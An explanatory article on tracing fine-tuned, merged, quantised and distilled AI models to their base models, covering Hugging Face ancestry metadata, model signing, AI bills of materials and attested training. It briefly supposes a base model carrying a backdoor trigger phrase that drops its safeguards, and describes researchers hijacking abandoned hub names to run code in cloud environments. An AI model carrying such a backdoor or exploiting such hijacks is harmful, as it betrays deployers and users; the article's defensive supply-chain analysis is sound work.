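# Tracing fine-tuned, merged and distilled AI models to their base models, and who answers for their safety

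## What is a derivative model, and why does its ancestry matter?

A derivative model is an AI model made by altering, combining or imitating existing models. Training a capable model from scratch takes money and computing power that few organisations have, so most people who publish a model start from someone else's. They usually publish the result on a model hub, a site that hosts models for download. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*. A model's lineage is the full record of which models it descends from and by which steps.

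### Weights

A language model takes in text and calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It converts the text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, which multiply them by large tables of numbers. Training sets the numbers in these tables, which are called weights. A program gives the model text, compares its scores with the token that actually came next, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the scores, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

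The size and order of the tables make up the architecture, which anyone can copy from a published description. The weights are the expensive part, and two training runs on the same design will not produce the same ones. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that no one can tell how a model behaves by looking at its weights, whereas an engineer can inspect a training script line by line.

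An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever its licence. The public gets only a closed model's answers, through a chat window or a programming interface. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take back weights that people have already copied. This asymmetry is central to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

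### An example chain

The models below are invented, but each step is one that people on the hub take every day.

| Model | Who makes it | How | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Company A | Trains it from scratch | None |
| I | Company A | Fine-tunes B to hold conversations | B |
| F | A hobbyist | Fine-tunes I on medical questions | I |
| G | Another hobbyist | Fine-tunes I on Japanese text | I |
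| M | A third person | Merges F and G | F and G |
| Q | A fourth person | Quantises M so that it fits on a laptop | M |

A small firm then downloads Q and builds it into a product. B is the base model of everything else in the table. Two models joined by a single step, such as I and F, are parent and child.

### What each step does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, though most change only a little. Ritch's study defines a distance between two models' weights that is 0 for exact copies and about 1.57 for models with no common ancestry. The median distance between 59 fine-tuned models and their parents was 0.141.

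An adapter gets much of the same effect with less computation. The modifier freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of extra ones beside them. In LoRA, the most common method, each large table W becomes W + UV, where U and V are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a U and V of width 16 together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The hobbyist who made F could publish a small file containing only the extra weights and let users download I separately. The file is useless on its own, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that it behaves unpredictably on any version of the parent other than the exact one it was trained against.

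Merging makes one model out of the weights of several, generally with no further training. Write each model as one long list of weights: θ_I, θ_F and θ_G. The difference θ_F − θ_I, which researchers call a task vector, is everything that fine-tuning changed in F. A simple merge adds the changes back to the common starting point:

θ_M = θ_I + α[(θ_F − θ_I) + (θ_G − θ_I)]

With α set to ½, this is the plain average of F and G. Averaging normally fails between models trained separately from random starts, because the two networks arrange their internal units differently even when they compute the same thing. Models fine-tuned from one parent still share the parent's arrangement. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) gives this as part of the reason that such models combine so readily. For example, merging a model that can code with one that can speak Japanese can produce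 a model that codes in Japanese. Merging needs no training data and sometimes no graphics processor. Crisostomi puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open language models.

Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision. Eight billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation adds no new knowledge to the model, but the rounding is not negligible. One 4-bit copy in Ritch's tests was 0.258 from its original, further than the typical fine-tune, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that quantisation can measurably lower accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning. People also tend to keep the parent's name for the copy, so two files that behave differently share a name.

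Pruning removes parts of a model, from single weights up to whole layers, and the pruned model often needs retraining to repair the damage. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B began as a pruned version of the eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B and then went through long distillation. Although this descent is documented, Ritch measured a distance of 1.565 between the two models' weights, which is barely distinguishable from no relation.

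Distillation differs from fine-tuning and merging because the new model need not take any weights from the original. Instead, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model by training on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher is open, the student can learn from its complete scores for each token. For example, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), on the Apertus family of Swiss open models, describes running the training text through an eight-billion-weight teacher and keeping about 131,000 scores for every token. If the teacher is closed, the student has to learn from its written answers.

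A student model trained from random weights has a teacher but no parent. More often, a student starts as an existing model, which is its parent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made small versions of its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning other companies' open models on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The parent is therefore Qwen or Llama, and the teacher is R1. Ritch's distances clearly distinguish parents from teachers, though the sample is small. Students were a median of 0.478 from their parents (11 pairs). They were a median of 1.568 from their teachers (4 pairs), which is the same as the distance between unrelated models.

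### What counts as descent

Definitions differ on whether a student model is a derivative of its teacher. The annotation instructions for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and downloads open models, define a model as derived if it is made by training, quantising or merging another model's weights. By that definition, the DeepSeek model above descends only from Qwen. The network company Cisco's longer definition, the *Model Provenance Constitution*, counts distillation as indirect descent, so under it the model also descends from R1.

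Neither definition counts resemblance alone as descent. Cisco lists eight kinds of similarity that do not qualify, including those between models of one family trained separately at different sizes, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and between a model and an independent reproduction, such as Open LLaMA, which copies Llama 2's architecture and tokenizer but not its weights. Distillation is harder to classify under Cisco's scheme, which bases descent on weights and excludes shared training data, because a teacher model's written answers are themselves training data. Plenty of text on the open web also now comes from models. The definition does not settle where imitation ends and ordinary training begins, and Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data blurs the line. The narrower term "weight descent" is useful because it covers only cases in which the child's weights started from the parent's.

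Counts vary widely with the rule used. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". By August its figure was 151,448, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 added each day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figure for that month as above 300,000. Growth of about 200 a day cannot explain the gap, so Alibaba must be counting something else, perhaps copies held outside the hub.

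### A graph with several parents

Fine-tuning, adapting and quantising each start from one parent model, so a family built only by these methods is a tree. Many families look like this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 147 models over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies, and only two had children of their own.

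Merges break the pattern, since M has two parents, F and G, and two routes back to the same grandparent, I. The result is a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from older models to newer ones, no path loops back on itself, and a model may have any number of arrows coming in. Teachers add a different kind of arrow. If the hobbyist behind F had collected the medical answers from a rival company's chatbot, F's parent would still be I, but that chatbot would be F's teacher and, through F, the teacher of M and Q too.

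*Darwin Family* (2026) describes models built by merging publicly available community releases. An open-weight model fine-tuned on reasoning text from Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 was involved. Other accounts on the hub have since published quantised copies. None of the models or copies contains Claude weights.

Ordinary programs also combine many packages, so Cesarano and Monperrus draw too sharp a contrast with AI when they describe software build records as single-parent trees. The 48 software projects in their own sample declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Their other contrast is more convincing. An engineer can often rebuild a program from its source and check that the result matches bit for bit, but repeating a training run gives different weights, so nobody can confirm a stated lineage simply by repeating the training.

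### The parties, and what they need to know

Company A is the upstream developer, the party that made a model others build on. The people who made F, G, M and Q are downstream modifiers, who change an existing model and use or share the result. The hub stores and distributes the files. The small firm is the deployer, the party that puts a model into service for users.

One party can hold several of these roles. The maker of F is downstream of company A and upstream of whoever made M. Some modifiers' models have a very large number of derivatives of their own. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds of other people's models, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Hugging Face also reported that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before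 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%.

No one in the chain can see all of it. Company A knows what went into B and I but not who downloaded them, and Tse and colleagues stress that developers lose track of weights after releasing them. The firm knows only what is on Q's page, and *modelDNA* (2026) describes the hub's field for naming a parent as "optional, unverified, and frequently absent".

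This matters most immediately when someone finds a flaw. Suppose B contains a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes it drop its safeguards. If B were a closed model on company A's servers, A could repair it once for everybody. Here A can publish a corrected B, but Q will stay unchanged until somebody rebuilds I, F, G, M and Q in turn. Tse and colleagues point out more generally that a few base models underlie a large share of applications, and that fixes reach those applications only if downstream developers choose to adopt them.

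Even listing the affected models can be impossible. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the set where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no software linked the dataset to the models descended from it, so no one could produce the list automatically. A tainted base model poses the same problem.

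Checking licences means tracing the record the other way, from Q back to B. B's terms may bind anyone who shares a model derived from it, and a merged model can fall under two sets of terms at once. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to shift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones over successive generations of models, sometimes departing from the upstream licence. A firm that checks only Q's stated licence may therefore be relying on a permission that nobody in the chain had the right to give.

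How sure one should be before declaring two models related depends on which of these jobs the answer is for. Cisco treats doubtful pairs as unrelated, reasoning that a false match can start a licensing accusation, while later reviews will catch a missed one. That seems right for licence disputes. For a backdoor, the opposite rule seems better, because an unnecessary check takes only an afternoon, while skipping an affected model leaves the flaw in service.

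Lineage is hardest to use when deciding who must test a model and who is responsible if it does harm. Company A may have tested I thoroughly. The hobbyists probably tested F and G for little beyond medical knowledge and Japanese, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. Perhaps nobody tested Q before the firm's customers used it. If Q then recommends a dangerous dose, an investigator with the full lineage can give the same prompt to I, F, G, M and Q and find the step at which the bad answer first appears. Without the lineage, the investigator has only Q's file and knows of no one involved except the firm.

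## What do model hubs record about ancestry, and how complete is it?

An investigator who has only Q's file would first check its model card, the page that describes a hosted model. On Hugging Face, the card is a plain text file that opens with metadata in a fixed format that software can read. An optional field in that metadata, `base_model`, holds the parent model's name. Nearly every figure on how the hub's models descend from one another depends on what uploaders enter in this field.

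### How the hub builds a family tree

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader enters the parent model's name, such as HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta, or a list of names for a merge. The hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy, and the uploader can override the result in a second field, `base_model_relation`.

In the example chain, the cards of F and G would each name I, M's card would list F and G, and Q's would name M. No card contains the whole ancestry, but the hub joins these single steps into a tree and lets visitors search for every model that declares a given parent. If M's maker leaves the parent field blank, Q and any other models built on M can be traced back to M but no further.

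M's maker is not required to fill in the `base_model` entry. Hugging Face states in its language model course that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Software often fills in the entry, since many training libraries write metadata into the card at upload, and outsiders can suggest corrections. In August 2024 a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed the missing entry for somebody else's model in *Add base_model metadata*, and the change was accepted.

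Hugging Face's scheme for declaring ancestry barely changed in the first eight months of 2026. On 28 May, *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) announced a filter that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised copy from search results. The filter presumably relies on the same declarations, so an undeclared fine-tune would still appear as an original. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for June lists no new relation type or compulsory field, and the documentation still listed the same four relations in August.

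### Steps that have no category

Distillation, pruning and format conversion do not fit any of the hub's four labels for how a model derives from its base. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, gives two examples involving format conversion. Qdrant/bge-small-en-v1.5-onnx-Q is a quantised copy of another model, converted to a different file format, and the hub has no label for the conversion. The uploader of mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B labelled it a fine-tune, which suggests further training, but it is only a format conversion of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B.

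Distillation is the more serious omission. DeepSeek could enter Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the parent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the base-model field has no place for its teacher, R1. Listing both would make the model look like a merge, because the documentation reserves lists of two or more models for merges.

Hub records can also label pruning as fine-tuning. The longest chain that Chen and colleagues found runs 40 steps, from Cohere's Command R to Citaman/command-r-1-layer. The name suggests that the maker was removing layers, but all 40 steps are labelled as fine-tuning. Even where labels exist, they may not be standardised. The dataset for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), an earlier attempt by Horwitz and colleagues to map the hub, has eleven different values in its relation column rather than four.

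### How many models name a parent

Chen and colleagues read the card metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. Of these, 540,838 (29.8%) named a parent. The study's headline figure is 31% because it also counts 25,184 models that name no parent but that other uploaders list as the parent of their own models. The models in that 31% account for 88% of all downloads.

Models listed as a parent of another model drew 82% of downloads, and models with a listed parent of their own drew about 15%, with some models in both groups. The 88% therefore does not show that people mostly download models with a documented ancestry. Most downloads go to a few well-known models at the top of the trees. Models several steps down, whose ancestry is hardest to guess, get far fewer downloads each. Those in the last third of a chain average 1,029, against 469,382 in the first third.

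Of the models that name a parent, 79.0% are fine-tunes (including adapters), 18.6% are quantised copies and 2.4% are merges. These figures are probably a little rough, because Chen and colleagues give the same total, 540,838, for derived models and for links between models. Every merge should add at least two links, so there should be more links than models.

Of 25,184 family trees, 80.2% contain five models or fewer, while the ten largest hold 30.7% of all connected models. The largest, under Qwen1.5-0.5B, had 32,554 members. Chains have an average length of 6, but merges inflate that average because each extra parent multiplies the number of routes back to an origin. Merging is the main operation in 48.5% of chains, although merges are only 2.4% of derived models. One merged model, Novaciano/BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65 parents.

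Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined metadata collected on 8 August 2025 for 1,922,385 models. They found that 29.6% declared a base model, close to the share Chen and colleagues found at about the same time. Only 7.1% named any training dataset. A fine-tune inherits from its data as well as from its parent, so for most models the record of ancestry is incomplete even when the parent is declared. Disclosure was only somewhat better among popular models, where 11 of the 41 declared fine-tunes that Chen and colleagues examined by hand named a dataset.

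The count in *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) is harder to reconcile with these. It found 305,636 derived models on 30 June 2025, whereas Chen and colleagues had found 540,838 five days earlier. The two papers nearly agree on quantised copies (98,143 against 100,564) and merges (13,028 against 12,799). Almost all of the gap is in fine-tunes and adapters, where *HuggingGraph*'s total is less than half of Chen and colleagues'. This may be partly because *HuggingGraph* set out to map language models. More than 90% of merges and quantised copies with a task label process text, but a third of the fine-tunes are for images, so leaving out image models would mainly reduce the number of fine-tunes. That would not explain the whole gap.

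Rahman and colleagues also report that only 2.79% of models, or 50,156, provide "a model tree". That is close to the 49,648 models that Chen and colleagues found to have declared children, so the figure probably counts parent models. It is little help in estimating how many derived models name a parent.

### How often the record is right

To test the declarations, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 378 models from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two reviewers checked each one against their own knowledge, developers' websites and code repositories, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.921 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

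| What the card has | Record correct | Record wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a parent | 172 | 5 | 177 |
| Names no parent | 122 | 79 | 201 |
| All models | 294 | 84 | 378 |

Of the 177 declared parents, 172 are right, a precision of 97.2%. Another 79 models should have named a parent and did not, so recall, the share of derived models whose cards correctly declare their parent, is 172 of 251, or 68.5%. This is slightly too high because it leaves out the five models with wrong declarations. All five were labelled as fine-tunes, and if they are all derived from other models, as the mislabelled format conversion is, recall drops to 172 of 256, or 67.2%. Because the sample is small, the true recall could be between about 63% and 74%.

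If a popular model's page names a parent, that is good evidence of its ancestry, but you can conclude little from an empty field. Obscurity and bad faith don't explain every gap. For example, Google's gemma-2b-it, the conversational version of Gemma 2B, had no link to its base model.

Gaps in the record compound along a chain of models. Suppose each step in the example has a 68.5% chance of being recorded, independently of the others. Tracing Q back to B takes four steps (Q to M, M to F, F to I, I to B), so the chance that all four are recorded is 0.685⁴, or about 22%. The second route through G raises it to about 29%. Real omissions are not independent, since a careful uploader tends to be careful every time, but a firm tracing Q's full ancestry will still probably find a gap.

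These rates cover popular text models and can't be generalized to the whole hub. Less popular models probably have less complete records. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards get shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

### What an empty field can mean

About 70% of the models in the June 2025 count named no parent, but not all of them had one to name. The sample of 378 included 201 blank entries. Of these, 122 were correct because the models were trained from scratch or otherwise original, and the other 79 (39%) were omissions.

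A second reason for blanks across the hub is that many repositories are empty or have almost no metadata. Rahman and colleagues found that about 550,000 of the 1.8 million models had no metadata beyond a name, and nearly 400,000 more were empty. The empty repositories have no ancestry to declare, but one with only a name might contain an ordinary fine-tune whose owner wrote nothing, or an abandoned experiment. Excluding the empty ones leaves roughly 880,000 models without a declared parent, and it is unknown how many of these are real omissions. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67.04% of the models they mapped had a card, and a model without a card has no place to list a parent.

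Haste seems to be the main cause of the omissions. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their applications. Of the publishers, 64.1% said time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, and 10.3% said the same of proprietary details about the base model. Few people hiding a parent model would say so in a survey, and only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part, so this is weak evidence about deliberate concealment. It is better evidence that ordinary gaps come from causes such as time pressure.

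In the same survey, 60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of users still used the hub's tags and cards to verify a base model. 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights, the only one of these checks that could expose a false label. 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users selected undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a lineage. Users' top three requested improvements to the system included compulsory declaration of parent models.

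### Deleted parents and silent updates

A model's ancestry record can become incomplete after upload if its parent is deleted. Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of the hub from 12 March to 2 July 2025. In an average week, uploaders added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190. Only 127 of the deleted models had declared children, but their removal left 528 descendants a week that nobody could trace back through the hub. At that rate, a year of deletions would make about 27,000 models untraceable through the hub, equal to 5% of all models that named a parent in June 2025. An adapter can also stop working when its parent is deleted.

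Deleting a parent model leaves a visible gap, but changing its files does not. Over the same period, 145,445 models (8.0% of the total) received a change that looked substantive, meaning that it touched more than the documentation and its title contained a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". Such changes were much more common among models with declared children than among the rest, affecting 13,666 of them, or a little over a quarter.

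The hub has a field for linking a model to a separate, newer one, called `new_version` in the documentation and `newer_version` by Chen and colleagues. Only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1%, used it, though most models never get a successor. The field doesn't record changes made inside a repository, and neither does `base_model`, which takes a model's name and not a particular version of its files. Suppose company A replaces the weights in I's repository a month after the hobbyist made F. F's card still correctly lists I, but anyone who downloads I to compare the two gets weights that F did not start from.

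Upload dates can sometimes show which of two models came first, but not when both were uploaded before 2 March 2022. Hugging Face began recording creation dates that day and gave every earlier model the same date, as Laufer and colleagues note.

### Names that change hands

A model's full name on the hub consists of an account name and a model name, as in Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's exact name, and every program that downloads the model by name will get the new one.

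The danger is hardest to spot after a transfer. When an owner moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and publish a model under the old model name. That model takes precedence over the redirect, and users of the old name notice no interruption.

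Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it. Both times they gained control of the environment running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. The underlying problem on the hub remained when they published in September 2025.

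They were concerned with malicious code, but a `base_model` entry is the same kind of name. If I's account disappeared and someone else took over its name, the cards of F and G would point to the new owner's model even though nobody had edited them. The entries would still look complete, and a count like the one by Chen and colleagues would include them among the declared parents.

Even references made in good faith can fail to identify a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model cards, many of them missing the account name, and could not match 2,321 of them, nearly a fifth, to a dataset on the hub.

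Saraf and Balassiano recommend that people who download models either pin them, which means requesting a specific saved version by its commit identifier, or keep a copy in storage they control. Chen and colleagues want the hub to do something similar for ancestry by requiring each derived model to include a checksum of its parent, a short code computed from the parent's files that changes if the files do. A checksum would show when a renamed or updated repository no longer holds the weights that the derived model's maker cited, but it would not stop the maker from citing the wrong parent.

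## Can a record of descent be protected against forgery?

A `base_model` entry is only text, which an uploader can get wrong or change later. Software publishers have long used cryptography to protect claims about where their files come from, and the same methods work on model files. These methods stop outsiders from altering a record unnoticed, but they do much less against a maker who writes a false record, and nothing when a maker writes no record.

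### Making the record for F

Protecting the record against forgery takes two tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a checksum designed to be hard to forge. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

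Suppose company A has published I together with a signed list of its files' hashes. The hobbyist who fine-tunes I into F could then make a record as follows:

1. Download one specific version of I, hash its files and compare the results with company A's list.
2. Hash the medical questions and the training configuration, which holds the settings, the random seed and the versions of the programs.
3. Run the training.
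4. Hash F's files immediately.
5. Write a statement that F, with these hashes, came from I, with those hashes, by fine-tuning on this data with this configuration.
6. Sign the statement and publish it beside F.

A signed statement of this kind is an attestation. Anyone who downloads F can hash its files again, compare the hashes with those in the statement, check the signature, and look up I's hashes in company A's list.

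A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, therefore recommends one signature over a list of all the files' hashes instead of a signature per file. A computer can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only some of them can check only those. The coalition advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could swap the files between training and publication. It also recommends a new signature after every change, so Q needs its own even though it is only a smaller version of M.

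### What the checks catch

A hash shows that files have not changed since somebody computed it, and a signature shows who vouched for the list of hashes. Even when both are valid, neither shows that F came from I. For example, the hobbyist could have started from J, a rival's model whose licence forbids commercial use, and copied I's hashes into the statement.

| What somebody does | Hash check | Signature check |
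|---|---|---|
| Alters F's files but not the list of hashes | Fails | Passes |
| Alters F's files and the list to match | Passes | Fails |
| Makes F from J but names I as the parent | Passes | Passes |
| Copies F, discards its record and signs the copy as a new model | Passes | Passes |

The coalition says users should decide which signers to trust, and trust a signer less after catching it in a lie. This penalizes signers who are caught but doesn't verify their statements beforehand. The penalty may deter a large company with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous hobbyist can open a new account in minutes.

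The coalition also expects signing to protect ownership, since nobody could pass off another model as company A's if A signs everything it releases. This is true, but signing doesn't stop somebody from presenting A's work as their own (the last row of the table). If the copy is exact, A can at least show that its hashes match an earlier signed release. But *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a study of lineage tests, notes that a hash stops matching after any change to the weights. Another minute of training would therefore hide the copy from this check.

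### Signing in practice

The main tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full release in April 2025. The tool handles any model format and accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to look after a key. A thief who steals a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious files. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in to an existing account and gets a certificate that soon expires. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

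Anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature means little by itself. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the person checking it has to specify the signing identity they expect. This would help against the account takeovers described earlier. A stranger who registers an abandoned hub name does not gain the old owner's signing identity, so the new files would fail the check.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the coalition, which calls NGC the first major hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has integrated the format too. NGC is a much easier place to start than Hugging Face, because NVIDIA controls what goes into it.

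These signatures protect a model's files, not the record of its descent. The coalition describes three levels of maturity: signing a model's files, linking its signature to those of the models it depends on, and attaching structured information about its training. In September 2025 it listed signed provenance statements as a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF tool. A signature at the lowest level on F would show that the hobbyist published it, but would include nothing about I.

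### Statements about how a model was built

Ordinary software already has formats for the missing part. in-toto is a standard format for signed statements that identify files by their hashes and make a claim about them. OpenSSF's model signatures use it, and their only claim is a list of hashes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a claim about which system ran a build, from which inputs and with which settings. Google (2023) argued that a training run can count as a build. On that view, F is the output, and I and the medical questions are inputs.

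SLSA's higher levels also require the service that runs the build to generate and sign the statement, so a developer cannot simply write in a different input. For F, this would mean training on a cloud service that records which weights it loaded. A buyer would then have to trust the cloud service instead of the hobbyist, which is usually an improvement.

A SLSA statement about F does not cover I, so the buyer must find and check I's own statement separately. SLSA's use on models also seems limited. The abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, published by OpenSSF (2026), describes AI models as still outside SLSA, in-toto and software inventories, and lists unsigned models and unverifiable training environments among the gaps.

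### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, and versions for AI also list models and datasets. These go further than a hub's model card because one document can cover a whole product, and a firm's security software can search it when somebody reports a flaw in a component.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is one of two dominant formats and can record descent as a typed link between two entries. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended it to cover AI supply chains in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. The standard is still changing. ISO lists version 3.0, which covers AI models, as a draft that will replace its 2021 edition. A first release candidate for 3.1, with updated AI and dataset sections, followed in January 2026, and Bennet (2026) set out plans for a second in *What's new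 in SPDX 3.1*.

CycloneDX, the other format, comes from the security foundation OWASP and has a "pedigree" field for a model's ancestors. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, illustrates the field with Unsloth's copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The example identifies the parent by its hub name, with no version or hash, so it is no stronger than a `base_model` entry and would break in the same way if Meta changed the files. The format can identify a model by its exact commit, as the guide does elsewhere, but records copied from this example will not include one.

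Version 2.0 of CycloneDX addresses trust more directly. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, each finding will carry its evidence, a level of confidence and the name of whoever asserts it. A record could then include both a maker's claim that F came from I and an auditor's finding that it came from J. OWASP planned the release for autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma expected in December. It counts more than 300 tools that use CycloneDX, but that figure mostly reflects how widespread software inventories are and doesn't show how many models come with one.

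Governments have issued voluntary guidance. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, including hashes of models and datasets and a signature by the document's author. Lineage has no field of its own and goes into a general description of the model, along with capabilities and limitations, which makes it harder for software to read. The guidance covers fine-tuning and distillation, the second of which Hugging Face's four labels omit. The group warns that a bill of materials is not enough unless organisations connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities.

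In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, updated the guidance for all software, including AI. It defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to work. An adapter needs its parent, but a fully fine-tuned F runs without I, so someone reading the definition literally could leave I out of F's SBOM. The G7 definition avoids this problem because it also covers components largely derived from others.

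In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) find that practice is still at an early stage, with no agreed required minimum. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally, perhaps expecting governments to ask for them. They propose a separate lineage field but concede that it may be hard to fill in precisely after merging or heavy retraining.

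### Proving the step itself

Some steps need no special proof because anyone can repeat them. Averaging F and G to make M is just arithmetic, and so is rounding M's weights to make Q. If the makers publish the hashes of their inputs, the settings and the exact program version, an auditor can rerun the program and compare hashes. Machines sometimes round differently, so the auditor may need similar hardware. Even so, a simple merge is among the easiest steps to verify, however hard merges are to document in general.

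Fine-tuning is harder to verify because repeated runs give different weights. One approach, proof-of-learning, saves copies of the weights throughout training so that an auditor can rerun short stretches of it and accept small differences. For a model with eight billion weights, a hundred 16-gigabyte copies take 1.6 terabytes of storage. *Training Leaves Traces* adds that models already released lack the saved material this requires.

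Attested hardware makes the rerun unnecessary. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program before it starts, then uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a report containing that hash. For F, the sealed program would hash I's files as it loaded them, along with the data and configuration, then train the model, hash the result and put all these hashes into the report. The hobbyist could no longer start from J and claim to have started from I.

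An auditor still has to read the program and trust the chip's maker, and anyone who extracts a key from a chip can forge reports. The chip does the training arithmetic much as usual, so most of the overhead comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. The hobbyist also needs access to suitable hardware. The OpenSSF talk describes a working pipeline that combines hardware reports with SLSA statements and Sigstore signatures, and a speaker biography from OpenSSF (2025) mentions a SLSA track for attested build environments.

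A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. It convinces a checker that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs, so the hobbyist could keep the medical questions secret. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents what it describes as the first such system for fine-tuning large language models with LoRA, and applies it to Meta's LLaMA-2 with real datasets.

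Making the proof takes much more computation than checking it. Training an adapter takes very roughly four operations per weight for each token, so ten million tokens through an eight-billion-weight model need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the proof has to cover all of them. Provers have shortcuts for large matrix multiplications, but proving a computation generally takes far more work than doing it. *ZKPROV* (2025), which proves that a model's training data carried an authority's approval, combines the proofs for all the layers into one, so checking that part takes the same time however many layers the model has. That helps a buyer with many models to check, but not a hobbyist who must produce the proof.

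Even a perfect proof covers only one step. Someone who wants to hide J could change a few of its weights, publish the result as an original model, K, and then fine-tune K into F on attested hardware. The proof that F came from K would be sound, but J would be missing from the record.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose everyone in the example keeps signed records except the person who merged F and G. The firm can confirm that Q came from M but cannot trace M any further back, even though company A and both hobbyists kept signed records. If A then announces a backdoor in B, the firm cannot tell from its records that Q may be affected.

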